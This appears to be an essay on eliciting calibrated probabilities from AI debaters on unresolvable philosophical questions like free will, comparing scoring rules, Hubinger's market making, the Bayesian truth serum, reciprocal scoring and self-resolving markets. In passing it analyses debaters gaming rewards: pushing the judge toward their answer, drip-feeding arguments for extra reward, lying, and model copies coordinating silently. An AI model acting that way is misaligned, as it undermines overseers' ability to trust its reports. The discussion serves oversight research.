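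In the comments on UK AISI's sketch, Dai told Irving he feared that debaters would ask judges questions unlike any they had considered, and that the judges might give confused answers or need a lot of time to think. He also doubted that human philosophy, which he considers path dependent, could withstand much pressure from systems trained to persuade.

Irving broadly agreed. He aimed to find protocols that report uncertainty when the questions in a debate differ too much from those people usually get right. He accepted that such a protocol could not compete with less cautious systems if most of the important questions were unusual. He suggested that part of the remedy might be to turn some of the philosophy into formal theories that software could apply.

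Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident that such a theory is correct. He gave decision theory, the study of rational choice, and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction, as examples of formal work that looked good at first but later turned out to have flaws. Irving considered both successes within limits, like Newton's physics, which is wrong but useful for most purposes. This did not reassure Dai, because an AI that answered every physics question with Newton's theory would sometimes fail disastrously, especially against an opponent who knew more accurate physics.

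Irving then explained how debate might handle this. Suppose AI systems have discovered a better theory than Newton's but can't explain it in a way that people can check. Physicists would still know the energies and distances at which they had tested Newton's theory. A debater could argue that a question falls outside that range. That claim is much easier to judge than the new theory. The system would decline the question and go on answering others.

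The everyday idea of responsibility might serve as the old theory in a debate about free will. It works fairly well for deciding whether to blame a sleepwalker or someone acting under threat, but gives no agreed answer about the designed woman. A system that declined to judge her could still help with ordinary cases.

The analogy with physics is weaker for finding the limits. Physicists can measure how far a new case lies from those they have tested, but thought experiments have no similar scale. A compatibilist could say that the designed woman is an ordinary case with an unusual backstory, and that she is clearly responsible by everyday standards. The debaters would then have to settle part of the free-will dispute to decide whether the protocol should return an answer.

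Irving acknowledged that his approach limits what people can learn from AI systems, since the systems may know things that nobody can safely use. This is acceptable only if people can manage without perfect answers, and they might not be able to if AI systems were competing with one another. He thought Dai's concerns were less likely to be decisive than Dai did, but he described the probability as "not that low". Dai answered that decision theory is much more confusing than the comparison with physics suggests.

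The commenter on UK AISI's sketch thought that ethics calls for deliberation and has no ground truth to discover. The commenter said the same of choosing priors, and attributed some of the confusion in decision theory to that choice. If this is right, people cannot be wrong about a fraction ε of ethical questions, so Irving's central assumption has no meaning in ethics.

A developer could still use the overwriting rule to learn whether a conclusion would change if people felt differently about a few cases, which is worth knowing even if no one's feelings are mistaken. For example, someone who drops compatibilism because of one story about a designed woman might want to know how much their conclusion depends on that story.

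In later comments, Dai has argued that if the world pauses AI development, it should resume only after people know how to build AI systems that are aligned and competent at philosophy and strategy. He does not expect philosophers to solve the underlying problems directly in the meantime. He would rather they explain the problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, many of whom do not yet recognise them. Topics in his 2026 interview with Forethought included whether a good future requires philosophers to converge or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

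## Paying debaters for calibrated uncertainty

When a protocol returns no answer, the user can't tell whether compatibilism came close to winning or never had a chance. An answer like "compatible, with probability 0.6" would be more helpful, and a designer can allow it by adding probabilities to the answer space. But a trained debater will report 0.6 only if that earns a higher reward than reporting 1. Whether it does depends on the reward formula and on what the developer compares the reported probability with after the debate.

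The aim is for debaters to be calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. For example, about 60 percent of the claims to which a calibrated debater gives a probability of 0.6 are true.

### Why the shape of the penalty matters

Suppose a judge will say "compatible" with probability 0.6 and "incompatible" otherwise. A debater who knows this must answer with a number *a* between 0 and 1. "Compatible" counts as 1 and "incompatible" as 0. If the debater loses the distance between its answer and the verdict, its expected loss is

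0.6(1 − a) + 0.4a = 0.6 − 0.2a

This falls as *a* rises, so the best answer is 1. If the debater loses the square of the distance instead, its expected loss is

0.6(1 − a)² + 0.4a² = 0.24 + (a − 0.6)²

which is smallest when *a* is 0.6.

| Answer | Expected linear loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters can never expect to do better than by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if they expect to do worse with any other answer. Squared loss, often called the Brier score, is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under the logarithmic rule, a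 debater who answers 1 and turns out wrong has an infinite loss, so a developer would probably have to forbid answers of exactly 0 or 1.

Kovařík and Carey use linear distance in feature debate. It does no harm there because the target is the judge's final belief, which well-informed debaters can predict exactly. When the target is an uncertain yes or no, debaters minimize their expected linear loss by answering 0 or 1, unless the chances are exactly even.

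### Keeping the game zero-sum

AI debate is zero-sum, but a proper scoring rule still works if each debater receives its own score minus its opponent's. The opponent's score depends on the opponent's answer and on the verdict. As long as the debater can't influence either, subtracting that score leaves its own best answer unchanged. If the best answer is 0.6 and one debater says 0.6 while the other says 1, the first expects to gain 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. At the only equilibrium, both say 0.6.

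Prediction markets can use the same idea in sequence. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market scoring rule in which each forecaster earns their own score minus the score of the previous forecast. A forecaster who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, and one who makes it worse loses money.

Giving the whole reward to the debater with the higher score instead pushes both debaters to claim certainty, even though the underlying score is proper. If the verdict is "compatible" 60 percent of the time, a debater who says 0.61 beats an opponent who says 0.6 in 60 percent of debates. The opponent can then gain the same advantage by saying 0.62, and this continues until both say 1.

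Prizes in larger forecasting contests create the same temptation. If 100 contestants all honestly answer 0.6 on ten independent questions, each with a 0.6 chance of a yes, a newcomer who also answers 0.6 ties with everyone and has about a 1 percent chance of the prize. A newcomer who answers 1 every time wins outright if at least nine of the ten answers are yes, which happens 4.6 percent of the time. Answering 1 every time has an expected total loss of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for answering honestly, but the prize depends only on who finishes first.

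### When the judge supplies the outcome

All these payments need something to score the answer against. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on eliciting predictions, notes that scoring rules rely on observing the outcome. A weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 can be scored the next day, but there is no comparable outcome to observe for whether compatibilism is true.

In the example above, the judge's verdict served as the outcome. Debaters trained this way become calibrated to the judge, so when they say 0.6, the judge says "compatible" in six debates out of ten. If the developer replaced the judge with an incompatibilist, the same debaters might learn to say 0.2 and be just as well calibrated.

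Debaters can also argue, which lets them move the target. If the judge's final belief is f and the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, paying the difference in squared loss gives the first debater

(f − a₂)² − (f − a₁)² = (a₁ − a₂)(2f − a₁ − a₂)

When a₁ is the higher answer, this rises with f, so the first debater will push the judge toward "compatible" whatever it believes. The further apart the answers are, the more each debater gains by persuading the judge.

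Proper scoring still affects which answers are optimal. When the judge's belief in a feature debate ends at 0.4 or 0.7 depending on who speaks last, linear loss makes every answer in that range optimal. Under squared loss with a random speaking order, the only optimal answer is the midpoint, 0.55. The midpoint alone doesn't show how much the judge's belief depends on who speaks last, so a developer should also report both ends of the range.

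Paying each debater separately would create another problem, because both would benefit from talking the judge into near-certainty, and they might not care in which direction. Srinivasan and colleagues show that forecasters who earn a logarithmic score against someone else's prediction do better by agreeing on a confident number than on an uncertain one. Each debater scores −0.67 if both say 0.6 and the judge ends at 0.6, but −0.33 if all three numbers are 0.9. Paying each debater their own score minus the other's removes this shared interest.

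Some recent debate protocols allow both sides to win. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a protocol in which a critic may agree or disagree with a proposed solution, and the proposer and critic can both win or both lose. Adding the critic improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing only the proposer in three of five model pairings, and made no significant difference in the other two.

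The tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles with known solutions. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether this result holds for subjects where no program can check the answer. For free will, a developer couldn't measure whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising the truth.

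### What a probability means for a necessary truth

Compatibilism is the claim that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Most philosophers would say that this claim, unlike a forecast of rain, is either necessarily true or necessarily false. A perfect reasoner would therefore give it a probability of 1 or 0, so it is unclear what a debater who says 0.6 could be right about.

Arithmetic has the same puzzle in a milder form. Each whole number greater than 1 is necessarily prime or necessarily not, yet someone without a computer can reasonably be unsure which. About one in 28 numbers near a trillion is prime, so a person who gives each of them a probability of 3.6 percent is calibrated. Someone who notices that large even numbers are never prime can give the even numbers 0 and the odd numbers 7.2 percent, and that person is also calibrated but knows more. Calibration therefore describes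 a person's answers to a group of claims, and two calibrated people can give the same claim different probabilities.

A probability for compatibilism can likewise express the uncertainty of a reasoner who hasn't been able to work out the answer. But it is hard to find similar claims to test it against. Philosophers have settled few of their large questions, and the ones they did settle were probably easier. A developer could instead train debaters on mathematical conjectures that a proof checker later resolves, and then ask them about free will. This might teach good general habits, but the developer would need settled philosophical questions to find out whether those habits carried over to philosophy.

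Repeated training on the same question also changes what a debater's stated probability represents. If the developer knew the true answer and scored debaters against it thousands of times, the debaters would learn to say 1 or 0. A probability that stayed at 0.6 through long training would show that the verdicts kept varying, perhaps because different judges heard the debates.

The question may also have no true answer. In that case, a developer could void the payment, as bookmakers void bets on a cancelled race. A debater might give compatibilism a 45 percent chance of being true, incompatibilism 30 percent, and the possibility that neither is true as stated 25 percent. Since only the first two cases lead to a payment, the debater's best report for compatibilism is 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6. A user would see the 0.6 but not the 25 percent chance that neither view is true as stated. Debaters could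 fix the report by giving that probability separately, but someone would still have to decide when to void the payment.

### Three numbers a debater could report

A payment scheme might elicit the probability that a thesis is true, the share of experts who hold it, or the belief a judge would reach after hearing everything. An honest, well-informed person can give a different number for each. For example, an incompatibilist philosopher might be confident in her own view, know from surveys how many experts share it, and predict the judge's conclusion from years of working together.

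| What the developer asks for | Her honest answer | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that compatibilism is true | 0.2 | No available test |
| The share of philosophers who accept it | 0.6 | A survey |
| The belief this judge would reach after hearing everything | 0.75 | An exhaustive debate with this judge |

She can consistently think that most of her colleagues are wrong and that this judge would probably side with them. A user who sees only "compatible: 0.75" will probably take it as the chance that compatibilism is true, so the system has to show what the number represents.

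Researchers have proposed several ways to reward predictions whose outcomes are unknown. On a deadlocked question, these methods mostly reward predicting what other people believe, and a developer may then hope that those beliefs are a guide to the truth.

### Predicting where the judge will settle

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed *AI safety via market making* in 2020 as a variation on debate. One model, M, tries to predict what a person will eventually think, while a second model, Adv, tries to change the person's mind:

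1. M predicts the probability that the person will finally give to "compatible".
2. Adv writes an argument meant to take the person's view as far as possible from M's prediction.
3. M reads the argument and predicts again.
4. They repeat this until M's predictions stop changing, and the person then states a final probability.
5. M's reward depends on how well it predicted that final probability, and Adv's on how far each argument shifted M's prediction.

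After training, the developer keeps M and discards Adv. Hubinger compares M's prediction to a market price. If the price is 0.6 and Adv knows an argument that would permanently move the person to 0.75, Adv can profit from it. M then learns to start closer to 0.75. The price is stable when Adv can't find any argument that would shift it.

Market making could help more than debate on deadlocked questions. A debate judge hears the best case for two answers, but in market making the person should eventually hear anything that could change their mind, including reasons to think the question is ambiguous. Hubinger also describes a version in which M predicts a written answer, so M could predict that the person would end up wanting to distinguish two meanings of "free". Nobody has to defend that answer against an opponent, so a judge's dislike of hedging matters less.

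M still only predicts a person's belief, and Hubinger acknowledges that people might find some false arguments more convincing than true ones. To discourage deliberate lies, he suggests letting Adv question earlier copies of itself and earn a reward for exposing a lie it told in a previous step. If two judges who both start at 0.5 would end at 0.11 and 0.89 because they find different premises plausible, a perfectly trained M would predict 0.11 for one and 0.89 for the other. This might suit a user who wants to know what they would conclude after long study, but it doesn't determine which judge is right.

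Some people may have no stable belief to predict. A newcomer who sides with whoever spoke last could keep changing their mind as long as Adv had new arguments. The final belief might also depend on the order of the arguments, in which case M would be predicting the result of one particular order.

Hubinger's method also requires Adv to optimize only for the immediate effect of each argument. An Adv that planned ahead might release its information in small pieces to get more total reward over the whole exchange. Hubinger thinks developers could detect this planning more easily than the longer-range planning that would cause trouble in ordinary debate, but he presents this as a judgment, not a result.

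A commenter on the proposal pointed out that market making also demands more from the person than debate does. They have to reach the right conclusion from the arguments they see, while a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. If the task is to add up a million numbers and each argument can add only two, a debate can find an error in about 20 steps, while market making might need about a million. M could shorten this by supplying subtotals, if the person trusts them. It is much less obvious how to break a philosophical question into smaller, easier ones.

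*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models. An automated market maker posts a price for a claim, and the models buy or sell according to their beliefs until the price settles. The final price is supposed to reflect what the models collectively believe, whereas Hubinger's M predicts the belief of a person. Language models that learned about free will from mostly the same books could agree on a price without any independent evidence.

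### Rewarding surprisingly common opinions

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, is a way to score survey answers when nobody knows the correct ones. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The score for choosing an answer is

log (actual share who chose it ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. People earn a second score for predicting the shares accurately. If the two scores have equal weight, the game is zero-sum, so it fits debate in that respect.

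Suppose that 60 percent of a group answer "compatible" and everyone predicted an even split. With natural logarithms, the compatibilists score log(0.60/0.50) = 0.18 and the incompatibilists score log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. If everyone had instead predicted 70 percent for "compatible", the compatibilists would score −0.15 and the incompatibilists 0.29, even though nobody's opinion about free will had changed.

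People have a reason to answer honestly because their own opinion is some evidence about what others think. A compatibilist should expect compatibilism to be a little more common than the rest of the group predicts, because the rest includes people who don't share that evidence. Everyone can therefore expect their real opinion to be surprisingly common. *Collective Revelation* states that this reasoning requires people's opinions to behave like independent random events, and everyone to know roughly how those events are distributed. The opinions of philosophers who learned about free will from the same teachers don't fit these assumptions well.

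The scoring was designed to get honest opinions, but researchers have also used it to look for the truth, by choosing the answer that is more common than people predicted. In an invented survey, 65 percent of people say that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they expect 90 percent of others to agree. The other 35 percent know that it is Canberra but expect 70 percent to say Sydney. On average, people predict that only 17 percent will say Canberra. Since 35 percent do, this method gives the right answer even though the majority is wrong. It works because the people who know the answer also know that many others get it wrong.

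In *Surprising Popularity*, the economist Robin Hanson says a big advantage of such a survey is that the people running it never need to learn the truth, and that the method can be used on almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. But there is less reason to trust the result on such topics. Compatibilists and incompatibilists both know the main arguments, and each side has an explanation of the other's mistake, so neither resembles the group that has heard of Canberra.

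Published surveys cause a further problem. If everyone has read the PhilPapers results and predicts the same shares, the actual shares will roughly match the predictions, and every answer will score about log 1, which is zero. Any remaining surprise may only show that some people hadn't read the survey. Debaters that are copies of one model would also score about zero, since they would all give the same answer and predict it correctly.

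Tests of the truth serum have had mixed results. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers showed people brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented, and asked which they recognised. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. Schoenegger and Verheyen later tested the method in psychology and experimental philosophy, with less success, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*. Their study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the design before they collected data.

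*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), another registered report, tested whether the method reduces dishonest answers in surveys, this time adding a payment partway through. Researchers use such surveys mainly to get people to reveal something they already know about themselves. Philosophers answering a survey have little reason to hide their views on free will, so even if the method eliminated dishonest answers, it would do little to resolve their disagreement.

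### Matching other careful forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict one another's forecasts. In their proposed design, an organiser divides people with strong track records into two separate teams. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and look for the truth, the best way to match that team is to do the same.

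They illustrate the main risk with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy guess gives 0, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Agreeing on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, since anyone who deviates loses the prize. If the others know that one of them always does the serious work, and everyone believes that serious work leads to the same number, 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

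Free will fails the second condition. Anna and Bob might work equally hard, yet Anna reaches 0.2 and Bob reaches 0.9. To match each other, they need a number that both expect the other to choose. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls this a Schelling point and says that it should be the most accurate answer if people expect each other to aim for accuracy. When Anna and Bob can't agree on what is accurate, 0.5 or the share of compatibilists in the latest survey is a more obvious choice.

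Karger and colleagues also model forecasters who care about both the truth and the prize. Such a forecaster does best by reporting a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. If the prize matters nine times as much as the truth, an incompatibilist whose own estimate is 0.3 but who expects the others to average 0.6 will report 0.57. A debater trained only on the prize would give its own estimate no weight and report 0.6.

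New ideas may also go unreported. Suppose a debater finds an argument that should raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.9, but thinks the other team has only a 10 percent chance of finding it. Under squared loss, its best report is 0.63. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 percent chance of finding the information, the team will miss it only 0.5 percent of the time. But fifty copies of one model would tend to find or miss the argument together. The copies could also coordinate without communicating, by expecting each other to give the same answer.

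The experimental evidence is encouraging for questions about observable events. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked people to predict quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices at the end of the month. Some were offered a bonus for being close to the real outcomes, and others for being close to an expert panel's forecasts. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median error scores were −0.53 for the first group and −0.52 for the second, which was not a statistically significant difference. A control group with no reward for accuracy scored −0.34. The group rewarded for real outcomes did slightly better (−0.61 versus −0.51) when the measure covered people's full range of predictions instead of only their middle estimates.

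Only the five most accurate people in each group received bonuses, which could have encouraged some exaggeration, but both groups had much the same incentive. A more important limit for philosophy is that the forecasters and the panel could look up the same case counts and weather reports. Their forecasts agreed because this evidence favored particular answers. The experiment can't show what happens when careful people study the same evidence and their views diverge.

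Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using reciprocal scoring for other things that are hard to score objectively, such as how insightful an explanation is. This may be a better use of the method for free will. A developer could reward debaters for predicting which explanations of the deadlock careful compatibilist and incompatibilist readers will find most helpful. These readers may agree on that even if they never agree on the answer, though debaters could still learn to predict their shared blind spots.

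### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market in which the last forecaster takes the place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns

r × log(q / q′) + (1 − r) × log[(1 − q) / (1 − q′)]

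where q is their own forecast, q′ is the one before it, and r is the final one. If someone raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 and the market closes at 0.8, they earn 0.17. If it closes at 0.5, they lose 0.09.

Paying people to agree with a later forecaster gives them a reason to mislead that person. The design counters this by placing enough people between the two, each with their own information, that one misleading forecast hardly affects the last one. The flat fee keeps anyone's payment from depending on someone who forecasts too soon after them. An organiser who wants about 20 scored forecasters and five on the flat fee would close the market with probability 1/25 after each forecast, giving each person about an 18 percent chance of receiving the flat fee.

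Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if everyone reasons perfectly and starts from the same prior, and if each person has private evidence that is independent of the others' once the truth is fixed. These conditions might roughly hold for a hundred doctors who have each seen different patients. But philosophers start from different priors, and they mostly share their evidence because they publish their arguments.

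If nobody has private evidence, the market has nothing to combine. The first forecaster might say 0.6 and everyone else could honestly repeat it, earning zero. People also repeat a number and earn zero in the uninformative equilibria that the design tries to discourage, so an organiser who saw a long row of 0.6s couldn't tell whether the forecasters had considered the arguments or copied one another. A market of copies of one language model would have the same problem, even over thousands of rounds.

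The organiser can also choose trusted people to make the last few forecasts. If those people are compatibilists, earlier forecasters will predict a compatibilist's final view. This makes the market similar to ordinary debate, with the trusted forecasters as judges.

Running a normal prediction market and paying out at the closing price would be worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this a bubble, because traders would bet only on what other traders will pay. Its example is a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, where the organisers paid out at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75 percent of the results correctly, but the traders had expected real results to decide their payments, so its accuracy doesn't show that a market works when traders know it will pay out at the closing price.

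Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their design. They describe the evidence on related methods as limited and mixed, so for now the proof is a better guide to when the market should work than to how people or language models would behave in it.

### Forecasting a later survey

A developer who wants to score debaters against a real outcome could ask them to predict the results of the next large survey of philosophers. If a debater says that 61 percent will accept or lean toward compatibilism and the figure turns out to be 64, its squared loss is 0.03², or 0.0009. The debater can't choose the result, and a proper scoring rule gives it a reason to state the share it expects.

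This rewards knowing what philosophers believe more than understanding free will. Support for compatibilism barely changed between the last two surveys, so a debater could do very well by repeating the last figure without understanding the arguments. The eleven-year gap between surveys is also far too long for training.

A quicker version would be to poll philosophers, randomly assigning some to read a debate transcript and others to read nothing. The developer could then pay debaters for predicting the difference between the two groups' answers. The results would arrive within weeks and show whether the arguments still move people who know the subject. But debaters who wrote the transcript could change the result by being persuasive. The developer could remove that conflict by having one group of models write the arguments and another make the predictions, as long as it paid the two groups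 separately.

The poll would also be noisy. If the true share is 60 percent, a random sample of 100 philosophers will typically be off by about five percentage points. Squared loss still makes the expected share the best prediction, but training would need many polls to distinguish a good forecaster from a slightly worse one, and the supply of philosophers to poll is limited.

A survey taken far in the future might be a better guide to the truth, if philosophers slowly converge on right answers. A debater could be asked to predict what share of philosophers will accept compatibilism in 2126, and its developer could use one of the other methods to reward it in the meantime. But convergence wouldn't prove that the philosophers were right. By then, many of them may have first learned about free will from AI systems, so the survey would partly measure what those systems had told them.
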